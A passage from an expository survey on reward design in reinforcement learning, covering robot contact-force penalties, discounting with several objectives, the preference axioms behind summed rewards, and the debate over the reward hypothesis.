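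Impulse is the easier of the two to score, but it is a poor measure of how gently a robot lands. Stopping the downward motion of the foot and body takes about the same impulse whether the landing is hard or soft. Over a longer walk, the ground also supports the robot's weight. A robot that weighs 300 N, walks for 10 seconds and has the same vertical velocity at the start and the end receives a vertical impulse of 3,000 N·s whatever its gait, so penalising this total would not teach it to land more gently.

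Recent robotics papers therefore use other quantities. *QuietWalk* (2026), on humanoid walking, penalises the squared force on each foot at every step. *FT-WBC* squares only the part of the force above a threshold. *MPC-Injection* (2026) includes a soft-landing penalty that applies to the contact force only on the step when a foot first touches the ground. Wang and colleagues penalise the squared force at each step of a landing and, in a separate term, the largest squared force within a short landing window.

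The table shows these penalties, without their weights, for the three readings above and for a softer landing with the same impulse. The threshold is 5 N.

| Quantity | Readings 3, 8, 6 N | Readings 6, 6, 5 N | A sum of per-step rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 1.7 N·s | 1.7 N·s | yes |
| Peak force | 8 | 6 | no |
| Squared force (*QuietWalk*) | 109 | 97 | yes |
| Squared excess over 5 N (*FT-WBC*) | 10 | 2 | yes |
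| Force at first contact (*MPC-Injection*) | 3 | 6 | yes, if the state shows whether the foot is on the ground |
| Largest squared force in the window (Wang and colleagues) | 64 | 36 | no |

The first-contact penalty ranks the two landings in the wrong order because the force is still building when the foot touches down. The window penalty ranks them correctly, but it needs memory. To detect a landing, Wang and colleagues carry over from the previous step whether the foot was in contact and a countdown of the steps left in the window. They also measure success by peak touchdown force, which they report their method reduces by up to 48.8% compared with a policy that relies on vision.

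The documentation of lav2, a smaller reinforcement-learning project, describes three versions of one contact penalty: the excess over a threshold, a yes-or-no check for any violation, and the total. When added up over a run, the yes-or-no version counts repeated violations, as a fixed penalty for every touch of the vase does. With a threshold of 5, readings of 3, 8 and 6 give a sum of 2.

### Forces between samples

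In *QuietWalk* the simulation runs at 500 steps per second and the controller at 50, so each control step contains ten simulation steps of 2 milliseconds. Suppose the force is 100 N on one of the ten and 10 N on the other nine. A reward computed from one force reading per control step will probably use 10 N and miss the peak. The true impulse over the control step is 0.38 N·s, but multiplying a single reading by 0.02 seconds gives 0.2 N·s, or 2 N·s if the reading falls on the peak.

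The remedy is to add up all ten readings inside the simulator for the impulse and keep the largest for the peak. The result must then be part of the next state, unless the state and action already determine it. Isaac Lab's contact penalty takes the largest force in the sensor's recent history and subtracts a threshold. This catches a spike between control steps if the history covers it. But if the history reaches back beyond one control step, the same spike counts more than once. With a history of two readings, one per step, the series 3, 8, 6 becomes 3, 8, 8.

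*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) averages the squared torque over the simulation steps in each control step. It also gives the robot 1 point for each control step on which it stays upright. At half the control frequency, a run of the same duration has half as many control steps, so the totals of both terms halve and their ratio stays the same. If the torque penalty were summed over the simulation steps instead, its total would stay the same while the points for staying upright halved.

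Fine sampling can also cause problems, because simulated impacts sometimes produce extreme values. *Olaf* (2025), which describes a walking robot modelled on an animated character, penalises changes in the feet's vertical velocity between simulation steps, but caps the penalty because very large values could destabilise the critic's learning. Above the cap, a harder impact adds no further penalty, so the total no longer measures how hard the impacts were.

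### Averages and ratios

When all runs have the same length, an average is just a rescaled sum, but if lengths vary, dividing every total by the same number can rank runs in the wrong order. For example, a run of 100 steps at 1 joule each averages 1 joule per step, and a run of 50 steps at 1.5 joules each averages 1.5. Dividing both totals by 100 gives 1 and 0.75, which reverses their order. This often matters in robotics, where a fall usually ends the run early.

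For runs that never end, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the long-run average as the expected total over $N$ steps divided by $N$, as $N$ grows without bound. This needs no step counter, because all such runs have the same length in the limit, but it ignores anything that happens only once. A robot that uses 1,000 joules to start up has the same long-run average as one that uses none. Another criterion, which *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces to David Blackwell, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount between some critical value and 1. Above that value, the exact discount doesn't affect which policy is best, although it still affects the totals.

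Ratios of two totals behave like averages over varying lengths. Issa and colleagues evaluate their robot by its *cost of transport*, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed. If a 500 N robot walks for one second at 0.5 metres per second using 100 watts, then for one second at 1.5 metres per second using 150 watts, its costs of transport are 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.3. Over the whole trip, however, it used 250 joules to carry 500 N over 2 metres, which gives 0.25. Energy and distance are each additive, so a designer can add up both during the run and divide at the end, but the division cannot be split over the steps.

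### Totals that ignore the route

Some additive properties depend only on where a path starts and ends. If $\phi$ assigns a number to each state, and each step from $s$ to $s'$ has a reward of $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the rewards sum to $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$. For example, a robot that climbs 3 metres and comes back down has a net height gain of 0. Its total climb of 3 metres is also additive, but depends on the route.

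Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh characterise this case by an axiom they call path-obliviousness, which makes any two paths with the same start and end equally good. They suggest that only the result matters in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, while the whole performance matters in gymnastics, figure skating and diving. If a path returns to its starting state and the property is not zero for that path, the property is not a difference of this kind.

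Such differences are useful when a designer cares about the final result but wants to reward progress along the way. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, trains an agent to edit diagrams that summarise the shape of data. The agent tries to lower an error $J$, and the reward for each edit is the reduction in error, $J_t - J_{t+1}$. Without a discount, the rewards over a run add up to the first error minus the last. Nasrin notes that with a discount, the intermediate errors no longer cancel exactly.

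### Two discounts in one reward

A designer may want to discount quantities differently, such as leaving energy undiscounted and discounting the user's comfort strongly. Each quantity alone is a discounted sum of per-step rewards, but in general their total can't be written as such a sum with a single discount.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount of 0.9. There is only one state. Over two steps, the combined values are:

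| First step | Second step | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| play | work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 |
| play | play | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| work | work | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 |
| work | play | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 |

No combination of one reward for play, one for work and a single positive discount can produce these values, or even rank the paths correctly. Play-then-work beats play-then-play, which requires a larger reward for work, but play-then-play beats work-then-work, which requires a larger reward for play.

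Over an endless run the conflict leads to procrastination. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, more than working forever from the start (3.00) or playing twice before working forever (3.18). So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same state with the same values and makes the same choice, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

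Pitis proves a general version of this result. He assumes the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions agree with its preferences tomorrow. The objectives may be any that satisfy these two assumptions, but each must carry some weight, and the agent must be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If there are at least three distinct policies, no combined preference can meet all these conditions.

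The proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, by which the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Take two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and discounts $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and let the combined preference have discount $\gamma$. Now compare two futures that follow the same first step. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between these futures in each objective's value, measured after that step. The reward for the first step cancels. Viewed from before the step, one can discount each objective separately and then add, or add first and then discount, and the results must agree:

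$$w_1 \gamma_1 D_1 + w_2 \gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

Pitis mixes policies at random to find two futures that have equal value under the first objective but different values under the second. Then $D_1 = 0$, and the equation gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$. Swapping the two objectives gives $\gamma = \gamma_1$. The combination is therefore possible only if the two discounts are equal.

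Pitis fixes this by adding one number per objective to the state. Each number starts at 1, and after every step the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount divided by the combined discount. Each objective's reward is multiplied by that objective's current number. With a combined discount of 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, on the second step. Play is then worth about 0.28 and work 0.3, so the agent works as planned. After discounting by 0.9, these rewards contribute 0.25 and 0.27, so all four totals in the table are correct.

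With constant discounts, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so a clock could replace them. Separate numbers become necessary when the discounts depend on the state and action, because the product then depends on the route. If the discounts also vary with time, the best action can depend on the time too. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that there is still an optimal policy in that case, which chooses its action based on the state and time. Storing these numbers and the time takes far less memory than storing the full history.

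The repair does not determine the combined discount. Pitis mentions the highest individual discount as one option but regards the choice as a normative question. The added numbers also commit the agent to the preferences it had at the start, which is a drawback if later preferences should count too. For that case, Pitis proposes letting the numbers drift back towards their starting weights, so that early preferences gradually lose influence. This drift would change the totals, so it does not suit a designer who wants to score a whole run by one fixed formula.

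## What the axioms behind summed rewards demand

Pitis's result about discounts starts from axioms about what a designer prefers. Papers by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh and by Bowling and colleagues take the same approach to summed rewards in general. Their theorems state exactly what a designer accepts by scoring runs with a sum. They also describe a looser form, in which each step has a multiplier as well as a reward, that can sometimes replace memory.

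### Preferences between lotteries

A *lottery* is a list of possible paths with a probability for each, such as a coin toss between near-near and detour-detour. $L \succsim M$ means the designer likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, $L \succ M$ means they like it strictly more, and $L \approx M$ means they are indifferent. Lotteries show how strong a preference is. A designer may rank 4 joules above 7 and 7 above 10, but only comparing 7 joules with a coin toss between 4 and 10 shows whether 7 is halfway between them in the designer's preference.

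In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$.
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, some mixture $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: $L \succsim M$ exactly when $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha M + (1-\alpha)N$, for any $N$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

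Preferences obey all four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ gives each path a number and the designer prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can construct $u$ by giving the best path a utility of 1 and the worst path 0. The utility of any other path is the probability $p$ that makes the designer indifferent between that path and a lottery that gives the best path with probability $p$ and the worst path otherwise. Suppose the designer wants to minimise expected energy, and the best path uses 4 joules and the worst uses 10. A path that uses 7 joules then has utility 0.5, because an even chance of 4 or 10 joules also averages 7. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero point.

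A designer who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a path property $F$ obeys the four axioms. This uniqueness then means that any other utility for the same preferences is $F$ multiplied by a nonzero constant, plus a constant. So if a summed reward represents these preferences, $F$ itself is a sum of per-step rewards, up to an added constant.

The four axioms don't restrict how the utility of a path relates to its steps. Each path is a separate outcome with its own utility. Specifying these utilities with fewer numbers requires further assumptions.

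As before, the examples use costs, so lower is better.

### A reward and a multiplier for each step

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom they call memorylessness, which requires that the past make no difference to how the designer ranks futures. For every path $p$ that ends in a state $s$, and all lotteries $L$ and $M$ that start in $s$,

$$pL \succsim pM \iff L \succsim M$$

where $pL$ means $p$ followed by $L$. Together with the first four axioms, this holds exactly when each step $e$ has a reward $r(e)$ and a positive multiplier $m(e)$ such that

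$$u(eq) = r(e) + m(e)\,u(q)$$

for every continuation $q$, with a utility of 0 for the empty path. The designer now needs two numbers for each transition instead of one for each path.

The proof uses the fact that two utilities for the same preferences can differ only in their unit and zero point. For lotteries $L$ that start where step $e$ ends, $u(L)$ and $u(eL)$ both represent the designer's preferences, because putting $e$ in front doesn't change the ranking. Therefore $u(eL) = m(e)u(L) + r(e)$, where $m(e)$ is the change of unit, which has to be positive, and $r(e)$ is the shift of the zero point.

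Suppose, for example, that the near route on the first leg leaves mud on the robot's wheels, which raises the energy used on the second leg by half. That route uses 2 joules and has a multiplier of 1.5, while the detour uses 5 joules and has a multiplier of 1. The totals are 5 joules for near-near, 9.5 for near-detour, 7 for detour-near and 10 for detour-detour. Energy is no longer additive, since 5 + 10 does not equal 9.5 + 7. But at the doorway the near route uses less energy whether the wheels are muddy (3 joules against 7.5) or clean (2 against 5), so the robot can choose well without knowing whether its wheels are muddy.

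Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a memoryless policy is always optimal for such preferences, as long as every policy has a well-defined value. The only change to the Bellman recursion is that the value of the next state is multiplied by $m(e)$. For an algorithm that accepts only plain per-step rewards, the state would still have to include the product of the multipliers so far, as in Pitis's repair for unequal discounts.

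### Why additivity sets the multiplier to 1

The next axiom, additivity, concerns two paths $p_1$ and $p_2$ that end in the same state. For all lotteries $L$ and $M$ from that state, all lotteries $N$ and $K$, and every probability $\alpha$,

$$\alpha\, p_1L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha\, p_1M + (1-\alpha)K$$

must hold exactly when

$$\alpha\, p_2L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha\, p_2M + (1-\alpha)K$$

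Replacing the past in the same way on both sides must never change the designer's choice. Because $N$ and $K$ can differ, the designer may have to weigh an advantage of $L$ over $M$ against an advantage of $K$ over $N$. The axiom therefore constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. If $N = K$ and $p_2$ is empty, $N$ drops out by independence and the axiom reduces to memorylessness.

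The proof that every multiplier is 1 needs one coin toss. Let $q$ be a continuation with a utility other than 0, and $\varnothing$ the empty path. Any lottery is as good as itself, so

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 \varnothing \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \varnothing + \tfrac12 q$$

Now put step $e$ in front of the first path on each side. Additivity allows this, because it only replaces an empty past with $e$:

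$$\tfrac12 eq + \tfrac12 \varnothing \;\approx\; \tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 q$$

Writing this in terms of utilities and doubling both sides gives $r(e) + m(e)u(q) = r(e) + u(q)$, so $m(e) = 1$ when $u(q) \neq 0$. If every continuation has a utility of 0, the multiplier has no effect, so we can also set it to 1.

The muddy robot violates this condition. Let $e$ be the near route on the first leg and $q$ the detour on the second. The left side is a coin toss between 9.5 and 0 joules, which averages 4.75. The right side is a coin toss between 2 and 5 joules, which averages 3.5. Each step occurs with the same probability on both sides, but with mud the energy also depends on whether the two steps happen on the same run.

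Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention an alternative axiom, which they trace to a 1976 work on preferences over time by R. F. Meyer:

$$\tfrac12 p_1q_1 + \tfrac12 p_2q_2 \;\approx\; \tfrac12 p_1q_2 + \tfrac12 p_2q_1$$

This axiom is the swap test with both sides divided by 2. It is proposed for use alongside memorylessness, which it already implies. If $p_2$ and $q_2$ are empty, the axiom becomes $u(p_1q_1) = u(p_1) + u(q_1)$, so the past only adds a constant. The two paths may reach their shared state at different times, so the resulting rewards don't depend on the time step.

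A more intuitive consequence of additivity is that when some parts of a run are fixed, the designer can ignore them and optimise each open part separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this as a practical check but warn that passing it doesn't prove additivity. Memorylessness alone doesn't guarantee that two better halves make a better whole. If the mud multiplied later energy use by 5, the near route would still use less energy on each leg taken alone, but near-near would use 12 joules and detour-detour 10.

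The last and strongest axiom is path-obliviousness, the one behind totals that ignore the route. In full, it allows the designer to replace a lottery with any other that has the same distribution of final states, even one that starts somewhere else. Let $L$ and $M$ start in one state and $\tilde L$ and $\tilde M$ in another, with $\tilde L$ ending as $L$ does and $\tilde M$ as $M$ does. Then

$$\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha M + (1-\alpha)K \iff \alpha \tilde L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha \tilde M + (1-\alpha)K$$

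The utility of a path is then $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ for some function $\phi$ of the state. The designer can find $\phi$ by picking a state from which the agent can reach all others and letting $\phi(s)$ be the utility of any path from there to $s$, since all such paths have the same utility. Energy fails this axiom because both routes lead from the start to the doorway, but one uses 2 joules and the other 5.

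Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a designer can add rewards of this kind to an existing reward as encouragement without changing the optimal behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses this use with the example of a runner whose goal is to beat yesterday's time. Unless the runner loses as much reward for slipping back as they gain for improving, they get the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again.

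Each property in this table fails the axiom in the row below it. The first property, which combines energy with disturbance, comes up again shortly.

| Axiom added | Score of a path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the first four | any number for each path | energy plus 5 for any disturbance |
| memorylessness | $r(e) + m(e)u(q)$, with $m(e) > 0$ | energy with muddy wheels |
| additivity | $r(e) + u(q)$ | energy |
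| path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ | net height gained |

### Discounts between 0 and 1

Bowling and colleagues get a similar formula from one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It assigns each step $e$ a discount $\gamma(e)$ between 0 and 1, and requires for all lotteries $A$ and $B$ that

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(e)}\,eA + \frac{\gamma(e)}{1+\gamma(e)}\,B \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(e)}\,eB + \frac{\gamma(e)}{1+\gamma(e)}\,A$$

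In utilities, this rearranges to $u(eA) - u(eB) = \gamma(e)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Putting $e$ in front multiplies every difference between futures by $\gamma(e)$. With $B$ empty and $r(e) = u(e)$, it becomes

$$u(eA) = r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u(A)$$

Together with the first four axioms, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest step. A discount of 1 everywhere gives the plain sum, and Bowling and colleagues prove that this case is equivalent to additivity. A constant discount below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. Bowling and colleagues use histories of observations and actions, and they don't assume that the environment is Markov.

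Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem allows any positive multiplier, including values above 1 such as the 1.5 for mud, while Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows multipliers from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues state that if the discount may be any non-negative number, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. This fails at 0, because after a step with discount 0 the designer is indifferent between all futures, including pairs where one was better before the step, and memorylessness forbids that. Their proof covers only positive discounts.

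*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) closes the gap by restating memorylessness so that each event must either preserve the ranking of futures or make all futures equally good. The multiplier is 0 exactly in the second case. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower version of the axiom, with one fixed discount for all steps. This matches common practice, but a fixed positive discount cannot drop to 0 when an episode ends.

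Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the rewards and discounts. The designer compares histories that contain one step or the same step twice. For each history, the designer then states the odds at which a lottery between the best and worst of these histories would be equally good. Since $u(e) = r(e)$ and $u(ee) = r(e) + \gamma(e)r(e)$, the discount is $u(ee)/u(e) - 1$ whenever $u(e)$ is not 0. Sorting the histories takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ kinds of step, far fewer than ranking all paths. The procedure assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms, but it returns numbers even when they don't.

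### Ending the count at the first disturbance

A discount of 0 on near routes is enough to score "ever disturbed" exactly. If each near route has a penalty of 1 and a discount of 0, and each detour has a penalty of 0 and a discount of 1, then near-near totals 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, near-detour 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, detour-near 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and detour-detour 0. All four scores are right, although the state still doesn't show whether the robot has touched anything. The first touch removes everything after it from the total, so a second touch adds nothing.

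The recursion works too. For a robot that tosses a coin on each leg, the expected cost from the doorway is 0.5. From the start, choosing near gives 1, since nothing counts after that, and choosing the detour gives 0.5. The average is 0.75, which matches the mean of the "ever disturbed" column.

The theorem with strictly positive multipliers excludes this solution. A robot that hasn't touched anything should take the detour at the doorway, but after a touch both routes are equally good, so the original form of memorylessness fails. The restated version by Shakerinava and colleagues permits the solution.

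A designer can implement the discount of 0 in several ways. Some algorithms accept a discount that depends on the step. Alternatively, the designer can end the run at the first touch. A plain sum with a penalty of 1 per touch is then exact, because no run can contain two touches, but the robot must stop there, or training must at least ignore the rest of its trip. In a third approach, which Bowling and colleagues use for goals set by an outside designer, the designer multiplies the discounts together and passes on rewards that already include them. The designer then has to keep track of the product, which in this example is 1 before the first touch and 0 afterwards, and so provides the missing record of whether the robot has touched the vase.

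A small example can make multipliers look more powerful than they are. They reproduce peak force in the two-leg building exactly if the first near route has a penalty of 8 and a discount of 0, the first detour has a penalty of 0 and a discount of 1, and the second-leg routes have penalties of 6 and 1. The totals are then 8, 8, 6 and 1. This works because nothing on the second leg exceeds 8 N. Suppose instead that the first leg peaks at either 4 N or 1 N, and the second leg offers three routes with forces of 1, 3 and 6 N. The overall peaks are 4, 4 and 6 N if the first leg peaks at 4 N, and 1, 3 and 6 N if it peaks at 1 N. No multiplier can turn one list into the other, because the first two routes tie in one list and differ in the other.

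The order of two pads is a similar case. On two legs, "$x$ before $y$" can be scored exactly by ending the count if $y$ is touched first and scoring 1 if $y$ is touched second. On three legs, the endings $xy$ and $yy$ both score 1 after an initial $x$, but they score 1 and 0 after an initial $y$. For a multiplier to work, the possible endings after each beginning must either have the same scores, up to a change of unit and zero point, or all score equally. This is a weak requirement when there are only two endings, so a designer should compare at least three.

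### The preference reversal at the doorway

Now suppose the designer also cares about energy and adds a single penalty of 5 joules if the robot disturbs anything, no matter how many times it does so.

| Path | Energy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, near | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| near, detour | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| detour, near | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| detour, detour | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the robot has already touched the vase when it reaches the doorway, the near route adds 2 joules and the detour adds 5, so the near route is better. If it has touched nothing, the near route adds 2 joules and the penalty, 7 in all, while the detour still adds 5 and is better. The ranking of the two futures therefore reverses depending on whether the robot has already touched the vase. A positive multiplier preserves the ranking and a multiplier of 0 makes the futures equal, so neither theorem's formula can produce these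 totals.

Ending the count at the first touch no longer helps, because the multiplier applies to everything that follows, and only the penalty should stop counting. With a discount of 0 after the touch, near-near and near-detour would both total 7, and the robot could use any amount of energy on the second leg without changing the total.

A negative multiplier would fit the numbers but break the Bellman recursion. With doorway costs of 7 and 5, a first near route with a cost of 19.5 and a multiplier of −1.5 gives 19.5 − 10.5 = 9 and 19.5 − 7.5 = 12. The recursion keeps the lowest cost at the doorway, which is the detour's 5, but with a negative multiplier the lowest cost there leads to the highest total. Requiring multipliers not to be negative allows the agent to choose at the doorway without knowing how it got there.

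The reversal also requires a penalty larger than the 3 joules that the near route saves. With a penalty of 2, the near route is better in both cases, by 3 joules after a touch (2 against 5) and by 1 otherwise (4 against 5). A multiplier of 3 on the first near route, with a cost of −6, then gives the right totals of 6 and 9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow this multiplier, but Bowling and colleagues do not. Even this solution fails if the second leg has a third route that uses 4 joules and touches nothing. That route ties with the near route before any touch, but is 2 joules worse after one.

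So far the robot could get the lowest total, 9, without memory by planning in advance to take the near route on both legs. When chance is involved, a robot without memory can do worse. Suppose the near route on the first leg is closed half the time, and the robot sees this at the start. The best plan is to take the near route on the first leg if it is open, then on the second leg take the near route after a touch and the detour otherwise. This plan averages (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. The best memoryless policy takes both detours and gets 10. Bowling and colleagues argue, for risk-sensitive goals, that an ordinary summed reward always has a memoryless optimal policy, so it cannot match a goal for which every optimal policy needs memory.

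The reversal remains even if avoiding disturbance takes strict priority and energy only breaks ties. After a touch, the next route can't change whether there was a disturbance, so the near route wins because it uses less energy. Shakerinava and colleagues study strict priorities of this sort, dropping the continuity axiom so that any added chance of an unsafe event outweighs every other gain. Their version stays memoryless because energy stops counting after an unsafe event. All unsafe paths are then equally bad, so near-near ties with near-detour even though near-near uses 3 joules less.

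For preferences that aren't memoryless, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state. Splitting the doorway into touched and untouched versions, which made "ever disturbed" additive, works here too. On the first leg, the near route gets a reward of −7, including the penalty, and the detour gets −5. On the second leg, the near route gets −2 from the touched doorway and −7 from the untouched one, while the detour gets −5 from either. Each of the four totals is then the sum of the rewards for its two legs.

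### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. Whether the doorway example refutes it depends on how one defines "goal" and "reward".

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a goal is only a particular way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer who wants one deterministic, memoryless policy can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. This reward identifies the right behaviour but doesn't specify how bad the alternatives are. When a goal is instead a complete set of preferences between lotteries, the hypothesis holds for per-step rewards only if those preferences satisfy the fifth axiom as well as the first four.

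A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the fifth axiom is unnecessary if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the change in any utility at each step can then serve as the reward. Bowling and colleagues accept that this makes the hypothesis trivially true, but object that such a reward may require complete memory, which a bounded agent or designer may lack.

The objection is strongest for properties that need the complete history, but "ever disturbed" needs only one bit. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) defines how much memory such intermediate cases need in problems with a finite horizon. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, give the same value to every future plan, and remain equivalent after any further step that both take. Haskell proves that no coarser memory supports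 a step-by-step evaluation of the same utilities. Counting only the costs still to come, the doorway needs two memory states, touched and untouched. For other preferences, few histories may be equivalent, and the memory then stays nearly as large as the full record.

Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who sees more than the agent. If the designer keeps a log of touches, their preferences can satisfy all five axioms with respect to that log, and they can give an exact reward at each step. The agent's state lacks this information, so the same route from the same doorway would bring a penalty of 2 on some runs and 7 on others, with nothing in the agent's state to explain the difference.

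More recent criticism is about the other axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas, although they acknowledge that it began as a way to organise research. They stress that writing down a per-step reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of outcomes, but the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values, such as justice and mercy, may not be comparable. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not propose abandoning rewards, but they ask designers to know what they give up by using them and to consider other ways of stating goals.

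Other researchers assume that a suitable reward exists. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) make this their first axiom in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* because they want to study how to learn rewards from people's choices between unfinished paths. In their model, a person scores an unfinished path by its rewards so far plus a value for its last state, based on what the person expects to happen next. Such expectations could complicate efforts to test the axioms behind summed rewards by asking people. Those axioms compare fragments of runs, but someone who judges a robot's arrival at the doorway may already be thinking about the second leg. Questions about finished runs avoid this problem.

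By 2026, Abel and Ho were treating reward as one of several languages for goals. They compare these languages by what they can express and how easily an agent can compute with them. Per-step rewards support dynamic programming, the family of methods built on the Bellman recursion, but many other languages in their comparison can express more. Temporal logic, which reward machines often represent, can describe patterns over time such as "$x$ before $y$", and Abel and Ho list it as supporting dynamic programming too. They leave open which axioms a goal should have to satisfy.

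## When a per-step penalty is good enough anyway

Energy plus a single penalty of 5 for any disturbance is not additive, because the better route from the doorway depends on whether the robot has already touched the vase. But a designer who only wants the robot to choose a good route may not need a reward that gives each route's exact total.

Written as scores to maximise, the true values are −9 for near-near, −12 for each mixed path and −10 for detour-detour.

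### Five demands on a reward

A designer can ask for any of the following, starting with the strictest:

- Exact values: the rewards on every path add up to the property.
- A ranking of paths: the totals put the paths in the right order.
- A ranking of policies: the expected totals put the policies in the right order.
- A set of acceptable policies: each of them has a higher expected total than any policy outside the set.
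- One best policy: the policy that the designer wants has the highest expected total.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to compare such requirements. If $g$ can be computed from $f$, then any two rewards that agree on $f$ also agree on $g$. The exact values of policies determine their ranking, and the ranking determines the best policy, so a reward that gets the exact values right also gets the ranking and the best policy right.

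Ranking paths correctly is enough to rank policies only when nothing is left to chance, because each deterministic policy then produces a single path. When outcomes are random, the sizes of the differences between paths also matter. Suppose three paths have true penalties of 4, 7 and 9, and a per-step stand-in gives them 4, 7 and 12. The stand-in ranks the paths correctly, but it gives a coin toss between the first and third paths an average penalty of 8, which is worse than a certain 7, while the true average is 6.5, which is better.

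A ranking of policies usually covers only memoryless ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) ranks probability distributions over paths instead, because a policy with memory can produce distributions that no memoryless policy can.

### Why one best policy is a weak demand

A designer can always single out one deterministic, memoryless policy by rewarding its actions. If runs vary in length, rewards of 0 for the right action and −1 for any other action are safer than +1 and −1, because an agent could prolong the run to collect extra +1s. With 0 and −1, the chosen policy scores 0 and no policy can score more. Other policies may tie with it, however. Abel and colleagues give an example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them.

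This kind of reward requires the designer to already know the right action in every state, which is often what training was supposed to find out. It also counts every wrong action the same, regardless of how much harm it does.

In the two-leg example, the best path is near-near, so the reward is 0 for a near route and −1 for a detour. Suppose the robot starts training with a detour on both legs and gradually becomes more likely to take near routes. If it takes the near route on each leg independently with probability $p$, the true expected cost is

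$$9p^2 + 12 \cdot 2p(1-p) + 10(1-p)^2 = 10 + 4p - 5p^2$$

The cost is 10 at $p = 0$, rises to 10.8 at $p = 0.4$, and returns to 10 only at $p = 0.8$. If training stops at $p = 0.7$, the robot's expected cost is 10.35, higher than at the start, even though its expected reward has improved from −2 to −0.6. Other per-step rewards don't solve this, because their expected totals change linearly with $p$ and so cannot get worse and then better.

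Subramani and colleagues compare ways of stating objectives by the policy rankings they can express, partly because training often cannot reach the best policy. When it can't, a reward that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is more likely to be useful than one that identifies only the best policy correctly. They also note that a set of acceptable policies contains less information than a ranking, because it does not rank the policies within the set or those outside it.

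### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

Abel and colleagues study the three middle demands: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of paths of a fixed length. They consider deterministic policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. They compare expected discounted total reward from the start, and treat the discount as part of the environment.

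The demand for acceptable policies has two versions. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to tie for the best total. The looser version, which the list above uses, only requires them to beat every unacceptable policy. Suppose a designer accepts everything except a detour on both legs. A reward of 1 for each near route gives the acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one a total of 0, which meets the looser version. No per-step reward can meet the strict version. If near-near and near-detour tie, the two routes on the second leg have the same reward, so detour-detour ties with detour-near, which is acceptable.

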